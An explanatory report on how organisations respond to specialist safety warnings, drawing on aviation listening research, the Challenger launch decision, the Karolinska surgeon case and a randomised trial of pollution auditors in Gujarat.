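# What Determines Whether Specialist Safety Warnings About New Technology Are Acted On

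## What it means for a safety warning to be acted on

A safety objection is a statement by someone with relevant expertise that a technology may cause harm, and that the people in charge of it should delay, change or stop it. Engineers, doctors and test pilots raise such objections about weapons, vehicles and drugs, and researchers at AI companies now raise them about new models. These objections sometimes change what happens next. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) describes how, in 1982, a reporter told Johnson & Johnson that a medical examiner had found that seven people had died from poisoned Tylenol, a painkiller. The company pulled the capsules from Chicago's shops and, after finding two contaminated bottles, recalled them nationwide. But before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers warned that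 seals in its booster rockets could fail and kill people, and the launch went ahead. *Safety Listening in High-Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reports that managers understood the concern and waived it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

Psychologists divide the subject into speaking and responding. Safety voice is the act of speaking up to prevent accidents and physical harm. *Speaking up to prevent harm* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019) reviewed 48 articles on it and identified 256 factors that precede it. Safety listening is how people respond when someone speaks up. Researchers have studied it far less, and *Safety listening in organizations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) found 36 competing terms or definitions for it. Only two of the 46 empirical studies it reviewed observed how people respond in real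 settings. The others asked people what they remembered or felt, or gave them hypothetical situations. Researchers therefore know a good deal about why people speak up but little about what happens afterwards.

### Five steps from hazard to decision

An invented example shows what has to happen. A company plans to start drone deliveries over a town on 1 November.

1. In October a battery engineer runs 60 battery packs in a cold chamber, and three cut out below freezing. She sees a hazard.
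2. She writes to the head of testing that the drones should not fly in the cold until the company has a better pack.
3. The head of testing takes the message to the operations director, who decides when flights begin.
4. The director weighs it: how cold the town gets, what a falling drone might hit, what a late start would cost.
5. The director bans flights below 5 °C until new packs arrive, or lets the launch go ahead as planned.

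The process can fail at any step. The company might never have bought a cold chamber. The engineer might keep quiet, or the head of testing might cut her memo to half a line on a slide. The director might write "noted" and move on. The director might also consider the warning carefully and launch anyway. That differs from the other four cases because the warning was weighed, though it could look much the same to the engineer.

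The engineer is the specialist, someone whose training or work equips them to judge the hazard. The director is the decision-maker, the person or body with authority to launch, buy, certify or release. The third role, the risk owner, is easier to overlook. The international standard vocabulary for risk management, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* entry, defines a risk owner as whoever has the accountability and authority to manage a risk. For a launch decision, a narrower definition is more useful, namely the person or body that signs for the risk and answers for it if harm follows. In the drone company, the risk owner might be the director, a safety manager or nobody.

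Large organisations sometimes define these roles in writing. In NASA's governance handbook (2023), a "Decision Authority" determines whether a programme is ready for its next phase. Where safety is at stake, specialists in engineering, safety and medicine must formally agree that the risk is acceptable, and the manager running the programme or operation must formally accept it. If the danger is to human life, as on a crewed flight, the people who will bear it, or their official spokespeople, must also agree to take it on.

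An objection counts as acted on when it changes the decision, through a delay, a redesign, a restriction, a further test or a cancellation. The temperature limit on the drones would count even though the launch date did not change. Holding a meeting about the objection or recording it in a log is not enough. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a watchdog group's review of dissent channels in US government agencies, distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from channels that require an investigation and a conclusion. POGO found few public cases in which either kind had led to change.

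*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes, for engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, a dissent process that must reach a conclusion. Anyone, however junior, can formally dissent from a decision by giving reasons why it is against the agency's interests. The two sides first agree on what they disagree about. Each then gives its view of the risks and consequences and identifies the specific points in dispute, and a decision follows. A dissenter who still objects can appeal, ultimately to the head of NASA. This process makes it very likely that somebody will weigh the objection, but the original decision may stand, and a dissent that is rejected at every level has not been acted on.

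A delay after a warning is weak evidence by itself that the warning was acted on, because decisions change for many reasons. The drone company might have postponed anyway because the propellers arrived late. Describing a warning as "acted on" also doesn't imply approval, since a decision-maker can act on a warning that turns out to be mistaken.

### Six ways to respond to a concern

The fourth step, the weighing, is the hardest to see from outside. The best available attempt to break it into observable behaviour comes from aviation, where recorders capture what people said. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie built a coding tool called EARS (Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up). They started from 45 transcripts of conversations between pilots, air traffic controllers and others before crashes and near misses. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not,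 because of luck or recovery. Their first version of the tool had nine kinds of response, which they merged into six after four rounds of trial coding.

| Response | What the listener does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Agrees and acts, confirms a plan, or passes the message to the right person | A controller tells an airliner taking off on the wrong runway to stop, and the crew stops |
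| Declining | Understands the request but disagrees, or cannot comply | A controller offers US Airways 1549, which has lost thrust in both engines, a runway; the captain says he is unable and may end up in the Hudson River |
| Questioning | Checks whether someone spoke up, or asks for more detail | A crew reports a failed engine; the controller asks how many people are on board |
| Elaborating | Adds facts, explanations or ideas about what to do | One officer smells burning, another confirms it, and together they work out that the cargo is on fire |
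| Dismissing | Ignores the concern, brushes it aside or silences the speaker | Two crew members warn of a stall; the captain of Kalitta 808 answers "I got it, back off" |
| Token listening | Agrees aloud, then does something inconsistent with the words | A pilot told to climb says the aircraft is climbing while it descends |

Implementing and declining are both forms of action. Questioning and elaborating are ways of finding out what the problem is, or sensemaking. The other two are failures to engage.

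Pandolfo and colleagues argue that rejecting a concern can be effective listening if the rejection fits the facts, respects the speaker, leaves people willing to speak up again and causes no harm. Earlier researchers had mostly treated agreement as the mark of good listening, partly because they measured listening by asking speakers whether they felt heard.

When a specialist's warning or suggestion is refused with a reason, the specialist can check that reason and respond. On Trans-Air Service 671, a cargo flight that had lost an engine, the first officer suggested landing at a military airfield, and the captain refused because he said the runway was too short. The first officer asked the controller how long it was. It was 4,000 metres, so the captain changed his mind and they landed there safely. A dismissal such as "back off" on Kalitta 808, which stalled and crashed, gives the specialist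 nothing to check and ends the conversation with the hazard unexamined. A stated reason still has to be followed up, though. On United 9963 in 1968, a warning horn sounded on take-off and the captain blamed the trim setting. The first officer correctly told him it couldn't be that, but they continued the take-off while trying to find the cause, and crashed.

None of the codes records a motive. The pilot who claimed to be climbing could no longer tell which way was up. Another pilot, who seemed to ignore repeated orders to leave restricted airspace, heard none of them because the plane's radio was on a different frequency, so that warning failed at the third step, not the fourth.

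"Implementing" also does not mean the same as "acted on". In 2017 the crew of Air Canada 759, lined up by mistake with a taxiway where other airliners were waiting, told the San Francisco controller that they could see lights on the runway. The controller replied that nobody was on the runway but them. Pandolfo and colleagues coded that reply as elaborating, although it did not address the lights, and coded the crew's "Okay" as implementing. A pilot on the ground averted a collision by saying on the open channel that the aircraft was heading for the taxiway. The controller then ordered the crew to abort the landing. In EARS, the pilot's intervention is called amplifying, and repeating a concern more forcefully is called escalating. The five steps can repeat several times before anything changes.

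Three trained coders independently applied these categories to 110 new transcripts, 10,560 lines in all, and their overall score on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A fourth coder, new to the project, coded 50 of the transcripts, and the result was nearly the same, 0.76. Both figures count as "substantial" agreement by the usual rule of thumb.

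Agreement varied widely between categories, which the overall score doesn't show. Alpha was 0.83 for questioning, 0.63 for implementing and 0.59 for elaborating, but only 0.24 for declining, 0.21 for token listening and 0.19 for dismissing. Gwet's coefficient, an alternative statistic, was 0.99 or above for those last three, because these responses are so rare that coders agree almost everywhere that they are absent. The low alphas are the figures to believe, because the raw counts differed so much. One coder found 51 cases of declining, another found 2 and the third found 72.

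That matters a great deal to anyone studying ignored warnings, because they need to distinguish a considered refusal from a dismissal. Pandolfo and colleagues attribute the trouble to rarity, which gave coders little practice, and to sentences that do several things at once. Cockpits are also a special setting, because the talk is urgent, the crews are trained in communication, and the pilots will be in the crash if there is one. None of this is true of a company deciding over several months whether to sell a product. The six categories can be used to describe responses in a company but not yet to measure them, and calling a particular manager's response a dismissal requires evidence about the reasons the manager gave.

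### When the warning is wrong

Whether a refusal was sound depends partly on whether the danger was real. Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, gives four combinations, whose names *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on sustained attention, sets out in a short primer. Applied to safety warnings, they look like this:

| | Danger is real | Danger is absent |
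|---|---|---|
| Specialist warns | Hit | False alarm |
| Specialist does not warn | Miss | Correct rejection |

Signal detection theory separates two things that people tend to confuse: how well someone tells danger from safety, and how readily they raise the alarm. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, a study of forensic trainees and novices, reports the first as sensitivity (d′) and the second as bias. Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real dangers that draw a warning, F is the share of harmless cases that do, and z converts each share into a distance on the bell curve. Suppose one engineer warns about 84% of dangerous designs and 16% of safe ones, and a colleague warns about 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally good judges. But the colleague warns on weaker evidence, and a manager who hears from both may well conclude that the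 colleague raises too many false alarms.

The table describes the warning, not the response to it. A decision-maker can act on or overrule either a hit or a false alarm. An organisation that acted on every warning would never overrule a hit, but it might never launch anything. Acting on a warning can also make it harder to tell whether the warning was correct. If the drone company grounds its fleet for the winter, no drone falls, and nobody finds out for certain whether the engineer's warning was a hit or a false alarm.

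Some warnings don't fit the table neatly. In 2001 a Japanese controller correctly saw that two airliners were converging but told the wrong one to descend. Its crew followed the instruction, although their collision-avoidance system was telling them to climb, and the two aircraft narrowly missed each other.

### Institutional features

An institutional feature is an arrangement, such as a rule, a reporting line, a budget or a grant of authority, that would remain if everyone in the organisation were replaced. Personal qualities such as courage and good temper are not institutional features, because they leave with the person.

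Even with the same engineer, cold-chamber result and director at the drone company, changing any one of several arrangements could plausibly alter what happens to the memo. The engineer might report to the manager responsible for the November launch or to a safety office with its own line to the board. The launch team might write and pay for the risk assessment, or someone else might. The burden of proof might keep the drones grounded until someone shows that the packs work in the cold, or let them fly until someone shows that they don't. The director might have an afternoon or three months to decide. A delay might lose the company a contract, while a falling drone would mainly harm the people underneath it. If the director says no, the engineer might be able to go to a regulator, a court or a newspaper, or might have signed an agreement not to talk. If the drones belong to an army, a commander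 may accept the risk on behalf of soldiers who have little say in it, with secrecy limiting who else can object.

Accident researchers have long argued for looking here first. *It is time to talk about people* summarises the work of the psychologist James Reason, who contrasted a "person approach", which blames whoever stood closest to the error, with a "system approach", which looks at everything that contributed to it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of the shuttle in 2003, took the system approach. In *History As Cause*, a chapter of its report, the board held individuals responsible for their actions but concluded that NASA's problems "cannot be solved simply by retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel". Elsewhere it warned that replacing or retraining the person at fault can leave an organisation wrongly believing it has fixed the underlying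 problem.

This judgement comes from one agency's accidents, and it separates people from institutions too sharply. A director's habit of always asking for bad news first is personal, but if the next three directors copy it, it becomes something closer to a feature of the institution. People also work around arrangements, good and bad, and a determined engineer will sometimes get a hearing that no one would expect from the organisation chart.

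The available cases also over-represent real dangers that somebody overruled, because investigators are most likely to reconstruct who warned whom after something has gone wrong. Few of the cases are false alarms or warnings that worked. Pandolfo and colleagues had the same problem with their cockpit recordings. Transcripts exist only for flights that ended in an incident, so the researchers could not say how often crews on ordinary flights raise a mistaken concern and a colleague rightly rejects it.

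## How a warning reaches the person who can act on it

At the drone company, one manager stood between the engineer and the director. The engineers who objected to Challenger's launch in January 1986 worked for a contractor in Utah and had three levels of NASA management above them. Their objection reached only the lowest of the three. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) questioned people on both sides of the argument, and their testimony lets readers follow the warning almost hour by hour.

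### Four levels of review

Before every shuttle flight, NASA and its contractors held readiness reviews at four levels. At Level IV, the contractors certified in writing that their hardware was fit to fly. Morton Thiokol did this for the solid rocket motors in the shuttle's two boosters. NASA's project managers made up Level III. For the boosters, these were Lawrence Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, was Level II. Jesse Moore, head of space flight at NASA headquarters, was Level I and chaired the final review about two weeks before launch. Marshall's director, William Lucas, was senior to Reinartz but was not part of this chain.

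Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings in each joint kept the burning gas inside. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the joints shut, but in a 1977 test they opened. Two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, sent memos to their superiors in January 1978 and January 1979. In the second, they called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to either memo. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the second ring was not a dependable backup, so a single failed seal could destroy the shuttle. Officials at Levels I and II then waived the rule that required a backup, and the flights continued.

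Hot gas had first burned an O-ring on the second flight, in November 1981. In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April and found that the first ring had never sealed and that gas had eroded the second. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, which by Marshall's own definition held until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy had the authority to waive the constraint and did so for six flights in a row, and then for Challenger's last. He told the commission that a constraint meant presenting the new damage at the next review and checking that it was within what earlier flights and tests had shown to be tolerable. NASA's rules required launch constraints to be reported to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about this one or its waivers. The paperwork for Challenger's reviews was several inches thick and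 did not mention the O-ring problem.

The constraint covered only the nozzle joints. Challenger broke up because of a failure in a field joint, which connects two booster segments, and Marshall never put a constraint on the field joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not doubted the predictions for the field joints after damage disproved those for the nozzle joints. He answered that his engineers had blamed the nozzle damage on a leak test at too low a pressure, and that the field joints were already being tested at a higher pressure.

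### The evening of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the launch site in Florida might cool to 18 °F (−8 °C) overnight. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53 °F (12 °C), in January 1985. On that flight, gas had blown past the first ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it. Cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly into the gap it has to close. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, asked his colleagues to prepare a recommendation and told them it should be an engineering decision, not a management one.

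The first conference call began at 5.45 pm. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, thought Thiokol was asking for a delay, while Reinartz thought it was only raising questions that needed looking into. Lovingood advised him to bring Lucas into the next call and to alert Aldrich at Level II. Reinartz told Lucas about the concern but did not pass on the suggestion that he join the call, and he did not contact Aldrich about it. Reinartz later confirmed to a commissioner that he was the one who decided not to escalate the concern.

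The second call, at 8.45 pm, linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring specialist, argued that the cold would slow the seals. Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75 °F (24 °C). Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had much more soot. The others asked him to quantify the danger and he couldn't, although he had been trying to get test data on the rubber since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch below 53 °F. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, the vice-president who signed Thiokol's flight certificates, who also advised against launching.

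George Hardy, the deputy head of engineering at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line.

The caucus lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both men gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four vice-presidents, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 pm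 Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Mason explained the change partly on technical grounds. He said that in tests, a ring with an eighth of an inch cut out of it had still sealed. Lund said the burden of proof had reversed. Thiokol normally had to satisfy Marshall that its motors were ready. That evening, Lund testified, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his side could not do it. Boisjoly described the same reversal. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, saw that the engineers could never have met such a standard. They could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held on the day. Mulloy denied that Marshall had ever asked for proof of failure.

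McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida. He said he would not want to be the one explaining to a board of inquiry why they had flown outside the motor's tested range. At about 11.30 pm Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed ice on the launch pad and the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy's reason was that the O-ring concern was a Level III problem, that Level III had resolved it, and that it broke no launch rule.

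| Position | Who | What they knew of Thiokol's objection before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Level IV | Thiokol's engineers and vice-presidents | The original advice, the reversal and the engineers' opposition to it |
| Level III | Mulloy and Reinartz | The original advice, the reversal and McDonald's objections, but not what happened in the caucus |
| Outside the chain | Lucas | That some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching, and that the issue was settled |
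| Level II | Aldrich | Nothing |
| Level I | Moore | Nothing |

Another warning did reach Aldrich the next morning, within a few hours, but in a weaker form than intended. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried that ice on the launch tower might strike the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Its division president in California told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that the company thought it unsafe to launch. The two vice-presidents who spoke for Rockwell at the 9 am meeting were less direct. One said that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly, and the other said that it lacked the data to be sure nothing would hit the shuttle. NASA's own engineering managers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and they recommended launching. Aldrich took Rockwell's position as a concern, not as a request to stop, and the launch went ahead. The commission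 found Rockwell's position ambiguous and the decision to launch in those conditions questionable, though the ice did not cause the accident.

### Blocked information or accepted damage

The commission's main explanation was that information had not reached the top decision-makers. It found that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. It concluded that the top decision-makers would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director testified that he would have waited until the temperature reached 53 °F. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that Moore told the commission he would have hoped to see Thiokol's concern go to Level II. Both men spoke after seven people had died, when it was hard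 to say anything else. Reinartz doubted that a call to Aldrich would have stopped the launch, because by then Thiokol and Marshall agreed.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers followed the rules and did not hide a danger. Over several years, the rules had come to allow the O-ring damage. She called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat repeated departures from expected performance as normal.

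The original design of the shuttle's O-rings allowed for no erosion. After gas burned two field and nozzle rings in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the worst possible erosion was 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. The reviewers accepted erosion as a risk of flying on the basis of that 0.005-inch margin. The nozzle ring that failed in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches. Engineers explained that the 0.090 limit applied only to rings that had sealed, and they attributed the failure to the weak leak test. Flights continued, and each one that returned with damaged rings was taken as evidence that the shuttle could fly with such damage.

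*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, also argues that the managers kept quiet because they were confident in the joint. It draws heavily on the recollections of Marshall staff, who had reason to prefer that explanation, but some of its evidence doesn't depend on their memories. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the erosion. The commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, but headquarters kept flying. However, the briefing left out the effect of cold, so officials there didn't know that cold would make the damage worse.

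Faults that came to be seen as normal also went unreported. Projects had to log every flight anomaly and report it to Level II. Once Marshall expected erosion, it no longer counted erosion as an anomaly and stopped logging it. At Challenger's final review on 15 January 1986, Mulloy reported no anomalies on the previous flight, even though it had come back with burned rings in both kinds of joint.

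The two explanations call for different reforms. If managers were holding information back, NASA needed shorter reporting lines and a duty to report upwards. The commission recommended a safety panel reporting to the shuttle programme manager, and NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* treats management structure and communication as one problem. But if everyone had honestly come to believe the damage was acceptable, better communication would mostly have meant that headquarters heard their reassurance sooner. In that case NASA needed someone outside the programme to hold it to the original requirement, as investigators urged after the loss of Columbia in 2003.

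Vaughan's account better explains the years before the launch, but the commission's better explains the last evening, because by then a contractor had broken with the accepted view and formally advised against flying. An official who had not spent years defending the joint might have weighed that advice differently, but because of Reinartz's decision, no such official heard it.

Neither account fully explains why nobody plotted the data. Of the 24 earlier flights, 20 had launched at 66 °F (19 °C) or warmer, and three of those had trouble in the field joints, as did all four colder flights. The people on the call instead argued about two flights, one cold and one warm, and each side could cite one of them. Thiokol's engineers were right about the cold, but they presented a weaker case than their own records supported.

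### Why speaking up is not enough

Some people who shared Thiokol's worry said little. Ben Powers, a motor engineer at Marshall, told his boss and the boosters' chief engineer that it was too cold to launch. Neither told Hardy, who was consulting his senior advisers and had asked them not to let him make a dumb mistake. Powers later explained that "you don't override your chain of command". His boss said Powers could have spoken for himself.

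Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken named this pattern in *Organizational Silence* (2000), arguing that when most people in an organisation keep their concerns to themselves, the cause is usually the organisation rather than individual timidity. Managers who dislike criticism, think they know best and assume staff are self-interested centralise decisions and provide few ways to send bad news upwards. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous. The paper is theoretical, has no measurements of its own, and fits Challenger only in part. Ray said he felt free to telephone anyone at Marshall and often had, and Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing until there was nobody left to try to persuade.

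Cockpit recordings suggest that crews stay silent less often than the theory implies, at least in emergencies. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, coded 14,128 turns of conversation from 172 cockpit voice transcripts. The crew had spoken up in all but two of the accidents. How much they spoke up varied with how others responded and with power distance, a measure of how far a national culture accepts inequality of rank. Speaking up and listening also changed over the decades in which airlines introduced teamwork training, but only in cultures with low power distance. The study shows that voicing a concern is often not enough, even when the person at the controls is a few feet away. It cannot show how often speaking up prevents an accident, because every flight in the sample ended in one.

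In *Safety listening*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Pandolfo (2025) applied the EARS categories to 412 aviation incidents to test whether listening helps a crew recover its shared understanding of what is happening, and whether that understanding reduces harm. The incidents supported both steps. But nobody assigned crews to listen well or badly, so an easier emergency could have produced both calmer listening and a milder outcome. The finding also applies most directly to people who have lost track of a situation, and less directly to Marshall's managers, who thought they understood theirs.

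In hospitals, formal reporting systems can discourage staff from raising concerns. For *Making soft intelligence hard* (2018), Graham Martin and colleagues interviewed 165 people, from senior leaders to front-line staff, at three teaching hospitals in two countries. The leaders said they valued concerns and wanted staff to raise them through formal reporting systems. These systems were meant to be fair, so staff had to provide evidence, and a report could have consequences for somebody. Staff who had only a suspicion or an uneasy feeling about a colleague often didn't want to turn it into a case, so some concerns went unreported. The study relied on interviews, so it explains how this happens but not how often. Boisjoly had a similar difficulty, because he could say that the cold was moving the joint "away from goodness" but others at the meeting wanted a number.

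### Five years of warnings at Karolinska

At Sweden's Karolinska Institute and its hospital, warnings about the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini continued for years, and the evidence steadily improved. Karolinska hired Macchiarini, who was known for replacing patients' windpipes, in November 2010, and he went on to implant plastic ones there. It dismissed him in 2016, after television and magazine investigations. *Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work* (Essén and Alvesson, 2026) reconstructs the period from 23 interviews with 17 people, 44 recordings of court testimony and 5,793 pages of documents. Warnings had reached managers at five levels.

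The early warnings were informal. Four of Macchiarini's five referees praised his technique but questioned his ethics and his appetite for risk. The recruiters sought another opinion from the mayor of Tuscany, who admired him. Four employees later told their managers that his patients were not recovering. Managers replied that the critics failed to appreciate an exceptional mind, and two professors said the work was too advanced for them to judge.

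The warnings were formal from 2014 on. The four employees submitted a 400-page report, and a researcher abroad filed an official complaint that Macchiarini had exaggerated his results in *The Lancet*. The institute's head referred that complaint to an ethics committee, which found the accusations unsubstantiated and treated the issues as questions in the philosophy of science. An outside reviewer then wrote about 1,500 pages and concluded that Macchiarini was guilty of research misconduct. The head cleared him anyway, arguing that doctors may try unproven treatments when nothing else works, although medical specialists later testified that some of the patients had alternatives. One unit stopped him from operating, but Karolinska as a whole continued to support him.

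Essén and Alvesson call the managers' method "ambiguity-juggling". Managers treated some questions as settled, such as whether Macchiarini was a genius or whose job it was to investigate, and others as impossible to answer, such as whether the surgery worked or what consequences an inquiry might have. Either way, finding out more seemed pointless. As the warnings grew stronger, the managers changed which questions they treated as settled and which as unanswerable. Essén and Alvesson deliberately chose an extreme case, and much of their evidence comes from people defending themselves years later, some of them in court. The study therefore can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that a warning can reach every level of an organisation, in writing and with strong evidence, and still change very little.

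### What a channel needs

Cutting the number of layers helps mainly because each layer summarises. In February 1985 Thiokol told Marshall's booster review board that low temperatures had made it more likely that gas would get past the O-rings. At the next review up, the presentation barely mentioned temperature. The review after that covered the joint damage in one sentence. Headquarters was told that the risk was acceptable, but not about the cold. This could happen without anyone lying, because each review covered more hardware than the one below it and had less time for each part. At Karolinska, though, managers at five levels had the warnings, so having fewer layers would not have been enough.

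A duty to escalate is more useful if it does not depend on the judgement of the manager who disagrees with the warning. NASA already required critical problems to go to Level II, but Mulloy and Reinartz decided that this one was no longer critical because they had resolved it by persuading the contractor to change its mind. A better rule would be to inform the next level whenever a contractor's head of engineering recommends against launch, even if he later changes his mind. Mulloy countered that Level III dealt with many problems that never went higher, and a rule that sent all of them to Aldrich would have overwhelmed him. But formal recommendations not to fly were rare, and Lucas could not recall Marshall ever knowingly overriding one.

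Powers needed a route around his line manager, and McDonald needed one around the two men he was arguing with, whose decision he opposed. The dissent process at NASA's Goddard centre, which allows appeals up to the head of the agency, is one example. But such a route helps only people willing to use it. Powers thought it improper to go over his boss's head, and the hospital staff feared what a formal complaint would lead to. A route that lets people raise a tentative worry without accusing anybody should bring in more warnings. Routes to regulators, courts and the press have more serious drawbacks and are discussed later.

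A written answer would have exposed several of these failures earlier, provided it recorded the objection as well as the decision. Miller's memos got no reply, so nobody at Marshall had to explain why he was wrong. On the morning of the launch, Lucas saw Kilminster's fax confirming Thiokol's recommendation to launch and understood from it that the cold would not matter. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Karolinska produced many written answers, but they addressed only parts of the complaint and omitted the patients' outcomes. A written answer should therefore state the specialist's strongest point, give the reason for overruling it, and be sent to the specialist before the decision takes effect.

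The cases most strongly support automatic escalation and an answer that includes the dissent. This ranking is a judgement from a few failures, because none of these studies compared similar organisations with different channels. With both measures in place on 27 January, Aldrich would have seen Boisjoly's objection, and Thiokol's reasons for rejecting it, about twelve hours before the launch. He might still have approved the launch, but he would have known that the engineers were against it.

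## Who owns and pays for the risk assessment

The party that does a risk assessment, the one that pays for it, the one that signs it and the one that can veto the project may all be different. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers assessed the risk from the cold, and Kilminster signed the company's conclusion. NASA paid Thiokol for its work, and NASA's managers could have stopped the flight.

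Whoever does the assessment chooses the tests, the data and the assumptions. Whoever pays decides how much to test and whether to hire the same assessor again. The signer accepts the result in writing and should answer for it later. A veto holder can single-handedly stop the project. At the drone company, an outside laboratory could test the battery packs, the launch team could pay the laboratory, a safety manager could sign the report, and the aviation regulator could refuse permission to fly. The company could truthfully say that outsiders had tested its batteries, but the laboratory would know that the launch team wanted to fly in November and would be ordering the next tests. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft discussed in the next section, had a similar weakness, because the aircraft's manufacturer wrote it for the military team that was paying.

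### A trial with pollution auditors

The best causal evidence on whether it matters who owns and pays for a risk assessment comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year randomised trial that they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants that were likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent the regulator a report. The plant chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates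 for a false report. But the average plant paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new arrangement and left 240 under the old one.

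| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Who checked the readings | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20% again |
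| Who could punish the plant | The regulator | The regulator |

The colleges came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Late in the second year they also visited a sample of plants still under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

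Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of their readings.

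The new arrangement cut such false readings by about 80%, though auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings just inside the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges. Better auditors do not explain the improvement. Many firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit when the plant had not hired it.

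About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed both groups and found that plants under the new arrangement polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

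Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over 10 times the limit. Accurate readings therefore mattered most to the heaviest polluters, which were the most likely to face such action. Even when an assessor reports honestly, the plant still needs a reason to expect that the decision-maker will act on the warning.

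The trial does not show that changing who pays would work by itself. The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source of the money, the size of the fee and the checking together, and they had too few plants to test each part separately. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing better work, and even with checks, auditors who were not randomly assigned would still have a reason to be lenient, because lenient auditors get hired again. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But it began for all the reformed plants at once, so something else that changed that year might have contributed.

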